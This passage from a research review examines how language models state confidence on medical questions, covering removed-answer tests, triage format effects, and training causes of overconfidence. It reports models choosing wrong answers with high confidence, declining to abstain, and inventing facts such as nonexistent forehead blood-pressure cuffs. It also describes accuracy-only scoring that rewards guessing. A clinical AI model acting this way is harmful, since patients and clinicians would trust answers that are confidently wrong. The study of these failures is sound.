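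Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then answered each case five times. None closely matched the spread of the physicians' ratings, and their answers were generally more concentrated. By one measure, a model's answers would have to move an average of 0.82 to 0.96 levels to reproduce the physicians' distribution. Some of this gap is noise, because two panels of five physicians would not match exactly either.

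This comparison shows that an agreement score is a poor estimate of how much doctors would disagree, but it doesn't prove that the models were overconfident. The physicians' spread comes from five people, while the model's comes from one system answering five times. A physician who rated the same case five times might give the same answer every time and still feel unsure.

Linzmayer and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. A physician reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases and rated the model's explanations of the uncertainty 4.75 out of 5 on average, with none below 4. The physician agreed with the model's level in only 10 cases, and with the panel's median in 6. GPT-5.4 could explain why a case was hard, at least after being shown that doctors had disagreed, but this did not mean that an expert would agree with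 its level.

### Measuring how far one finding should shift a diagnosis

Medical schools have a test for this kind of case, the script concordance test. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe it as a way to assess clinical reasoning in ambiguous or uncertain situations. Each question gives a short vignette, a hypothesis and one new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

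For example, a 74-year-old man has become forgetful since his wife died, and the hypothesis is depression. The new finding is that hints do not help him recall a list of words. This points toward Alzheimer's and makes depression less likely, but doctors may disagree about how much less.

The answers of a panel of experts serve as the scoring key. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, for instance, used 13 geriatricians who had not helped to write the questions. In the usual scoring method, an answer earns the number of panelists who gave it, divided by the number who gave the most popular answer. Here is how 13 imaginary experts might rate the finding about word recall:

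| Rating | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| −1 | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

A model that answers −2 moves in the right direction but too far, and scores 0.375. The experts would average 0.74 on this question, because five of them did not give the most common answer. A score of 70% on a script concordance test is therefore much closer to expert level than 70% on a licensing exam.

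Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave this kind of test to ten language models in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025). They collected 750 questions from ten datasets in several countries and specialties, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists these scores:

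| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They used the ends of the scale too often, "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" in the researchers' words, and too rarely answered that a finding changed nothing. This was especially true of models trained to reason before answering. Still, the best model, o3, is one of these. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, beat the other three in the table.

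Extreme ratings don't necessarily indicate high confidence, because a finding can make a diagnosis much more likely and still leave it improbable. A model might also use +2 for the same change in likelihood that a doctor would rate +1.

The results for irrelevant findings are harder to dismiss, because "no change" means much the same to everyone. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, about 30% of the questions included a finding that should not have affected the hypothesis, and the models treated it as significant 90% of the time. In a real case, several such findings in a row could make a model nearly certain without any useful evidence.

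The models in this study are now well behind the best ones, and some systems may already do better on script concordance tests. Hudon (2025) concludes that trained generative models can reliably simulate expert reasoning on these tests, but a model that has learned to reproduce a panel's answers may not have learned when the panel is right.

### Whether a panel's disagreement can set the right confidence

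If six of ten doctors on the panel diagnose depression, a model should not necessarily be 60% confident in depression, because a share of votes is not a probability of being right. Suppose ten doctors each think depression is 60% likely. If they have to name one diagnosis, all ten will choose depression, and the panel will be unanimous even though each member sees a 40% chance of being wrong. The doctors may also all share the same mistaken belief. *Pain Management in Older Adults* acknowledges that its scores measure agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard.

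The votes also depend on who is on the panel. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel re-scored diagnoses for 30 cases that expert panels had already scored. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. Votes from small panels also vary more by chance. *ER-Reason* (2025), which adapts script concordance questions to emergency medicine, used three physicians per question because of the expertise and work involved. If 60% of doctors favor one answer and 40% another, three doctors picked at random will still be unanimous 28% of the time.

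These are good reasons not to train or grade a model as if 60% of the votes meant a 60% chance of being right. But the votes are still useful, because disagreement limits how accurate the doctors can be. If a panel splits evenly between two diagnoses that can't both be right, at least half of its members are wrong. Over many such cases, doctors like these will be right at most half the time. If a model gives its answers 95% confidence on the same cases, that confidence is justified only if the model is far more accurate than the doctors. A strong model may be, but someone would have to show it on cases whose outcome is known.

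Agreement among the panel's doctors offers no comparable guarantee, since they can all be wrong. A hospital could therefore reasonably distrust a very high confidence score when doctors disagree, without taking their agreement as a reason to trust one.

For some decisions, informed opinion is also the best standard available. It may never be clear whether a person with a mild fever should have seen a doctor within two days or two weeks, because a good outcome doesn't prove that waiting was wise. In such cases, a model can still usefully give a number for how divided doctors would be, as long as it labels that number as an estimate of opinion.

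Whether a patient has dementia or depression often becomes clear over time. Researchers could record a model's confidence and several doctors' diagnoses at the patient's first visit, then compare both with the diagnosis two years later. That would measure how often the model is right when doctors disagree, which synthetic vignettes and a panel's votes can't do.

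## Questions whose correct answer has been removed

Nazzal's patients had either dementia or depression, and the model could choose either one. But when a patient has an unfamiliar disease, the right diagnosis may not be among the possibilities the model considers. Tahermazandarani and colleagues simulated this by deleting the right option from exam questions. In a milder test, they kept all the options but warned the model that the question might be incomplete.

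Both tests used the same 500 MedMCQA questions and five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence. The researchers counted a wrong answer with a confidence above 80% as a confident error. The rates below are shares of all 500 questions.

### Warnings that change no facts

Each model answered every question four times, once without a warning and three times with warnings of increasing strength. The mildest was "Some clinical details may be incomplete." The strongest was that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis", with an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. Each cell shows the result without a warning, then the result with the strongest warning.

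| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8%, 83.6% | 80.9%, 79.8% | 3.4%, 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4%, 80.4% | 90.9%, 89.5% | 18.0%, 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6%, 68.2% | 90.1%, 86.0% | 24.8%, 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0%, 75.0% | 90.8%, 89.5% | 22.2%, 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8%, 49.6% | 98.7%, 97.1% | 49.8%, 49.2% |

The warnings lowered average confidence by only 1 to 4 points, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to account for the uncertainty. But the warnings didn't change any clinical facts. Many MedMCQA questions are short tests of knowledge, so a note about incomplete clinical details may not apply to them. Accuracy also stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model should not have lowered its confidence. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, and the strongest warning doubled its underconfidence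 from 1.9 to 3.8 points.

Two of the models also responded to the warnings, though the averages don't show it. The share of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence fell from 84% without a warning to 51% with the strongest one. For GPT-4o the share fell from 83% to 66%, and the mildest warning produced most of that drop. Some of these answers may have moved only from just above 80% to just below it, so the models may not have become much less sure. Still, a hospital that sends every answer at 80% or below to a doctor would have caught more of their errors with the warnings than without.

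A fairer test is to withhold real information, and stated confidence did fall when Ren and colleagues and Nazzal did so.

### Taking away the right option

In the second test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and placed this new option at random among the other three. A model that chose it got credit for abstaining, and any other choice counted as wrong.

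| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong answers | Average stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 79.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

The Llama figures can't all be right, because they show more confident errors than total errors. Llama's first two percentages add up to only 95.4%, so the researchers may have excluded unreadable replies from the count of wrong answers. If those replies count as wrong, the error rate is 84.4% and the contradiction disappears. Either way, Llama was confidently wrong about four times in five.

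GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models on the intact questions, abstained less than 25% of the time, which is the rate expected from picking letters at random. But it was less than half as likely as GPT-4o to make a confident error. Its average confidence was 12 points lower than on the intact questions, while GPT-4o's was about 5 points lower. The prompts for the two tests differed, so the missing option may not explain the whole drop, but GPT-5 evidently could lower its stated confidence and still give an answer.

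Whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 is safer therefore depends on how a hospital uses the output. Suppose a hospital gives each model 1,000 questions whose correct answer has been removed. If it sends a case to a doctor only when the model chooses "insufficient information", 618 of GPT-4o's errors and 808 of GPT-5's get through. If it also sends every case where the model's confidence is 80% or less, those numbers fall to 428 and 186. GPT-5's 186 is still far more than the 34 confident errors it made per 1,000 intact questions.

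ECE ranks the two models in the opposite order, with 0.600 for GPT-5 and 0.486 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence was 50 points above its accuracy, so its ECE could reach 0.600 only if it was underconfident in some bins. It probably gave low confidence scores to some of its correct "insufficient information" answers. That would make sense if the score meant confidence in a diagnosis, but the scoring treats it as confidence that abstaining was right. A prompt that allows abstention and asks for a confidence score needs to specify which of the two the model should report.

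Reading the answer probability would not have helped much with GPT-4o, because it averaged 88%, close to the stated confidence. For Llama it averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from four equally likely options, while its stated confidence was 97%. The 28% figure is suspicious because the similar Llama 3.1 8B had a median answer probability of at least 93% in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. The software may have read Llama's scores at the wrong place in its reply.

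### Whether the wording of the option explains the failure

The second test has a more basic problem, which is that deleting an option removes no information from the question. If the question asks which drug causes a certain side effect and the list omits that drug, the information is still sufficient, and the accurate choice would be "none of these". A model that knows the answer might reject "insufficient information" as false and then choose the least bad of the other three options.

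In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of the replacement option matters by replacing the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They instructed the models to choose "None of the Above" after ruling out everything else. They ran 17 models on questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and on real cases from the *JAMA* journals' Clinical Challenges series, which ask what the doctor should do next. The 15 open models answered 1,200 questions from each source, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400.

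On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time when those options were offered instead. The average across all 17 models followed the same order on all three sets of questions. The objection is therefore partly right, since GPT-5.2 abstained twice as often when the option was accurate. But even then, GPT-5.2 picked a wrong answer in about half the cases, and GPT-4o did so in about 70%. Several open models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, chose "None of the Above" less often than random guessing would have.

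Guo and colleagues suspect that models avoid options that give them less authority. At least some of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model that has ruled out three treatments has grounds for choosing "None of the Above", but ruling them out doesn't mean the model needs help or doesn't know what to do.

The *JAMA* cases also have their own weakness. When a question asks for the best next step and that option has been removed, the second best may still be reasonable. For example, a doctor might order a CT scan if MRI is not listed. Guo and colleagues did not measure how close the wrong options were to the right one, so some answers counted as errors may be acceptable decisions.

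Rejecting a whole list is harder than choosing from it in any case. To choose the right answer, a model only has to find it more plausible than the others. To reject the list, it has to find every option implausible. If a model correctly rejects each wrong option 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all of them with this probability:

- one wrong option: 0.8 = 80%
- two wrong options: 0.8² = 64%
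- three wrong options: 0.8³ ≈ 51%

This fits what Guo and colleagues found on the *JAMA* cases. As the number of wrong options rose from one to three, abstention fell nearly twice as fast as accuracy, and three to four times as fast for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning, which could let a model work out its own answer before comparing it with the options, raised abstention by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases.

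In another version, the list contained both "None of the Above" and "I don't know". The models were to choose the first if they could confidently rule out the other options and the second if they were too uncertain to decide. On the *JAMA* cases, they chose a wrong answer 71% of the time on average and "I don't know" 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on every set. Guo and colleagues report that just adding this option can push models toward wrong answers. The share of wrong answers changed by up to 30 points for small models. For GPT-5.2 answering directly, it rose by 3 points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on MedQA, but changes that small could easily be due to chance with 400 questions.

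The paper defines the "humility deficit" as the difference between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate, and finds that it generally grows with model size. This is less bad than it sounds, because the deficit grows whenever accuracy rises faster than abstention, even if both improve. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 has the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the paper's "None of the Above" results, GPT-5.2 is well ahead of GPT-4o and of every model that fell below chance.

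### Missing answers and questions with no answer

MetaMedQA, which Griot and colleagues introduced in 2025, mixes ordinary exam questions with some whose right answer is missing and some that nobody could answer. It therefore separates these last two cases, which "insufficient information" combines. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tests two OpenAI models, one small and one much stronger, on MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions. The models gave an answer and a confidence, and indicated whether they needed more information.

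| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The stronger model, gpt-5.5, did better on every measure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become more overconfident as they improve. But although it made no errors on Nazzal's vignettes, it still failed to identify about a third of the questions whose correct answer was absent and 44% of the unanswerable questions. Its average confidence was also high when it was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.819, so reviewing its least confident answers would find many of the errors, but a fixed confidence cut-off of 80% could still miss many.

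The small model did slightly better on unanswerable questions than on missing answers, while gpt-5.5 did better on missing answers. This makes sense if recognizing a missing answer depends on knowledge, since a model that can identify the right drug can check whether it is on the list. Knowledge helps less when the question itself is faulty, because the model has to recognize that no amount of knowledge would answer it.

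### Problems that only look like textbook cases

A question can also mislead a model while its right answer stays on the list. Kim and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, that resemble familiar exam problems but need a different answer. They built on the *Einstellung* effect, a finding from psychology that people who have learned one way of solving a problem keep using it where it no longer works. The questions use three kinds of trap:

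- A familiar clue appears alongside a fact that cancels it. A patient takes a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain.
- A standard diagnosis or treatment looks tempting, but the case lacks a fact that would justify it. The right choice is to ask for more information, an option in 53 of the questions.
- A test result lies near the usual cut-off for treatment, but the patient's circumstances make that cut-off inapplicable.

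The questions don't require specialist knowledge, since Kim and colleagues kept one only if most of a panel of three physicians considered it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Yet when o1 was asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, it answered that the measurement should be repeated and claimed that special cuffs, which do not exist, can take it on the forehead. GPT-4o argued that a patient without a brain might have a brain bleed.

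Five physicians averaged 66% with a two-hour limit, or a little over a minute per question. The best models in the study, from 2024 and January 2025, did worse. DeepSeek-R1 got 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. All four models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were more so. They often repeated the same wrong answer, so asking again would not have revealed the mistake.

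The answer key may contain errors. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians gave answers that were wrong according to the key. DeepSeek-R1 matched the key in at least 11 of 15 runs on nine of these questions and in at most four runs on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced mixed results across runs. But a competent model would also consistently miss a question whose key is wrong, as the physicians did. The researchers also inspected the eight questions that both the model and the physicians missed and found no systematic flaw, which is better evidence that the questions are sound. Without the 20 disputed questions, the physicians' accuracy rises to 73%.

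Models have improved a lot since then, though these questions remain difficult for many of them. Across the 61 models in *Medmarks*, the average score was 37% on mARC-QA and 78% on MedQA. These averages include many small models, so they are a poor guide to how the best models would do.

### What changes when the model answers in its own words

All of these tests make the model choose from a list. In a conversation, it could name the missing drug, ask a question or give advice that depends on the answer. If this format causes the failures, the tests exaggerate the danger.

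Research on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, offers the most direct comparison of formats. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Its prompts required a letter from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now), forbade clarifying questions and demanded a confidence score. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, first tried an asthma emergency of their own on five models, 25 times in each format. Three of them changed completely:

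| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The advantage of free text disappeared when the same researchers ran the original study's 60 cases on six models, although that one case alone suggests that multiple choice was the problem. The models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original prompt. They did so 78.7% of the time when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 84.4% of the time when the models saw the patient's wording but had to choose a letter.

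Free text looked worst on the four clearest emergencies, where the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompt and 50% of free-text answers. But in all of those free-text failures, the models advised same-day care. The scale has no same-day level, so the language models that graded the answers recorded them as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the models told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further check gave a bad result. For a person with worsening asthma, this may be good advice or a dangerous delay, depending on whether they can do the check and understand the result.

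The effect also varies between models in the same family. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to three small open models. Gemma 3 4B got 55% right when forced to answer with a letter and 72% in free text. The larger Gemma 3 12B got 82% with a letter and 72% in free text. Many of the 4B model's errors with letters came from which letter stood for which recommendation. Its accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers shuffled the letters.

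They also found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state, while the model was processing the case, whether the patient needed emergency care, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. At the point where Qwen3-8B began its answer, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance. The same drop occurred before free-text answers, so it does not explain why the formats differ. These results suggest that a model can give the wrong letter even after detecting the emergency.

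These results make the failure rates from the removed-option tests unreliable estimates of how often models would fail in a conversation with a patient. They do not show that the real rate is lower, because none of the triage cases had its right answer removed and free text changes what a grader has to judge. Gemma 3 12B gave conditional advice in four of its free-text answers, and a physician considered three of them appropriate. A four-option multiple-choice test can't credit such an answer, and a confidence score for it would not refer to a single recommendation.

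### From a missing option to an unknown disease

The models' training data covered nearly every disease in these tests. Researchers can invent a condition to test models on something they could not have learned. In *Pattern recognition or medical knowledge?*, Griot and colleagues (2025) made up an organ called the Glianorex, had leading language models write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it in English and French, and tested other models without showing them the textbooks. The tested models scored higher than physicians by exploiting shallow cues, according to Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

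The Glianorex does not exist, and the proper response to a question about it is to say so. The models picked the keyed answer often enough to suggest knowledge of the organ. Language models had written the questions, so the keyed answers may have had a recognizable style. High confidence scores could look well calibrated on such a test, although the model had no information about the subject. A model reading the chart of a patient with a new disease would have no answer options to compare.

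A missing answer is in one way easier to detect than a new disease, because a model that knows the right answer can work it out and notice that it isn't listed. A model trained on text from before COVID-19 could only have noticed that influenza and ordinary pneumonia fit the first patients imperfectly, and for many patients they fit rather well. But a list of options also puts pressure on the model to choose one, which a patient's chart does not. GPT-5's 19% abstention rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often it would recognize something new.

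The mARC questions come closer to the case of a known disease with an unusual presentation, because the model has all the knowledge it needs and must avoid answering from the familiar pattern. But they usually contain one decisive fact, such as the absence of a brain, that makes the textbook answer impossible. There is no such fact when an older patient with diabetes has a heart attack that causes nausea but no chest pain. Indigestion is also possible, so the model would have to keep both diagnoses open until the patient has an ECG.

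## Why models stay confident on unfamiliar cases

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by tuning it on example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Researchers have traced overconfidence to both stages, but some of their explanations account better for why models give wrong answers than for why they are highly confident in those answers.

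### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ask why a base model writes false statements at all, even if everything in its training text is true. They compare writing a statement with an easier task, which is sorting a half-and-half mix of true statements and random errors, and prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V| / |E| − δ

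Here |V| / |E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration. For example, a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is 1/364. If the training text never mentions the birthday, sorting the right date from wrong ones has an error rate of 50%, and a well-calibrated model will get nearly every such birthday wrong.

For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

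Much of medicine follows patterns, but a drug reaction described in a single case report is close to a one-off fact. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that models invent more about a concept the rarer it is in their training text. It also found that models behave similarly on rare and nonexistent concepts.

This explains errors but not overconfidence. A calibrated base model that has never seen someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.3%. The software would pick one date and the sentence would sound definite, but the answer probability would be tiny, and ten repeated answers would probably name ten different dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the errors are also avoidable, because a model can say "I don't know".

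Base models tend to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this for nearly all the base models it tested, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, when they answered without reasoning first. Much of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from post-training.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. With four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers select models and training methods by their scores on such tests. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

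They propose telling the model, in each question, that a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average. One with an 85% chance loses 0.5 points, and a blind guess among four options loses 6.5.

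Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how accuracy scores can favor the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore scored higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower score had come from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer correctly.

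A developer who looked only at accuracy would also reject some safeguards. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. This cut its errors from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%.

This theory explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it states 95% confidence in its answer. The model would get the same accuracy score if it guessed and stated 25%.

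Telling a model about the penalty also doesn't fully solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A negative score with a 9-point penalty means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or training may have left a tendency to answer that a line in the prompt can't undo.

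### Tuning on human preferences

To tune a model on preferences, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and record which one people prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score R than the rejected one by minimizing

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher scores. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this bias.

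*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. The researchers made two copies of each answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was the rejected one from its preference pair.

The researchers also measured calibration before and after preference tuning. The table shows the ECE of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning. For the last column, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and had the ordinary reward model grade the replies.

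| Question set | Before | After ordinary tuning | After tuning that included confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 |
| School mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 |

After ordinary tuning, ECE fell on four of the six sets and accuracy rose on the same four, so this table doesn't support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary tuning harms calibration. The harm is clearer in the last column, where ECE rose on five sets. On the common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 72% to 77% but AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so stated confidence became almost useless for finding errors. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a confidence score less reliable,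 at least in a small model from 2024.

Comparisons that cover more of post-training show a larger effect. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to ECE.

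*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that tuning on example conversations alone also makes models overconfident, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give each token in the examples slightly less than full probability, reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. This suggests that training toward a single fixed answer contributes to overconfidence.

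The chat format may make a model more confident in an answer by marking it as the model's own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A hospital could try presenting the model's diagnosis as a colleague's before asking for a confidence score, though the model might then defer to the colleague.

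### Rewards for correct answers only

Another form of reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a patient's symptoms make appendicitis 60% likely and gastroenteritis 40% likely. A model that names each disease in proportion to its likelihood averages a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always names appendicitis averages 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of "appendicitis" toward 100%, although that answer is wrong 40% of the time. Both the answer probability and the agreement score will then be too high.

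This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the training does nothing to correct it. Some researchers now add confidence to the reward. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead blame the practice of judging each answer separately, because a model's description of its own reliability has to match its behavior over many answers. But the Brier score also judges one answer at a time, and it rewards accurate confidence. The simpler explanation is therefore that the reward leaves out confidence.

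The results for models that reason are mixed. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) cites evidence that writing out a chain of reasoning can improve how models express confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. In the study of the Spanish entrance exams, most combinations of model and setting were also underconfident. Rewarding only correctness may raise answer probabilities, but it evidently doesn't make every recent model overstate its confidence.

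### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Models sometimes decline to answer, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

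Some features were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

When the researchers amplified the unknown-item feature, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. The model normally declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when they amplified the known-item feature. On average, though, amplifying the known-item feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

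Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar mechanism. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes the model as declining by default unless features for known entities suppress the refusal. This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention.

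A half-recognized syndrome could cause the same kind of error. A model might have seen the syndrome's name many times in lists of possible diagnoses but never read how to treat the syndrome during pregnancy. The familiar name would suppress the refusal, and the model would suggest a treatment that suits similar diseases. This is plausible but untested, because the experiments used only the names of people, films, cities and songs.

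A new disease can cause ordinary symptoms, as COVID-19 did when it first appeared, so a patient's chart may not contain any unfamiliar names. If a model declines to answer mainly when the input contains something unfamiliar, it may not decline in such a case.

### Errors and textbook patterns in the training text

Pretraining teaches a model what people write, which can differ from what happens to patients. As a made-up example, suppose 95% of the descriptions a model has read of older patients with nausea but no chest pain are about indigestion, and 5% are about heart attacks. The model could reasonably learn to give indigestion a probability of 95%. If 20% of such patients who have diabetes are having a heart attack, a diagnosis of indigestion will be right for only 80% of them. Textbooks tend to describe typical cases, so a model could match its text perfectly and still be overconfident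 about atypical patients.

Kalai and colleagues list two related causes of error. A base model can copy false statements from its training text, and it can fail on a question that differs from that text. Their example of the second is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The mARC questions exploit the same weakness.

If most of the training text on a topic repeats a misconception, the model gives the wrong answer a high probability. Its sampled answers then tend to agree with each other, so agreement scores miss the error. Post-training removes some common misconceptions, but it probably helps less with a misleading pattern that affects only a few unusual patients.

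### Internal signals that don't reach the stated number

A model's internal state can contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal state to predict whether an answer is right.

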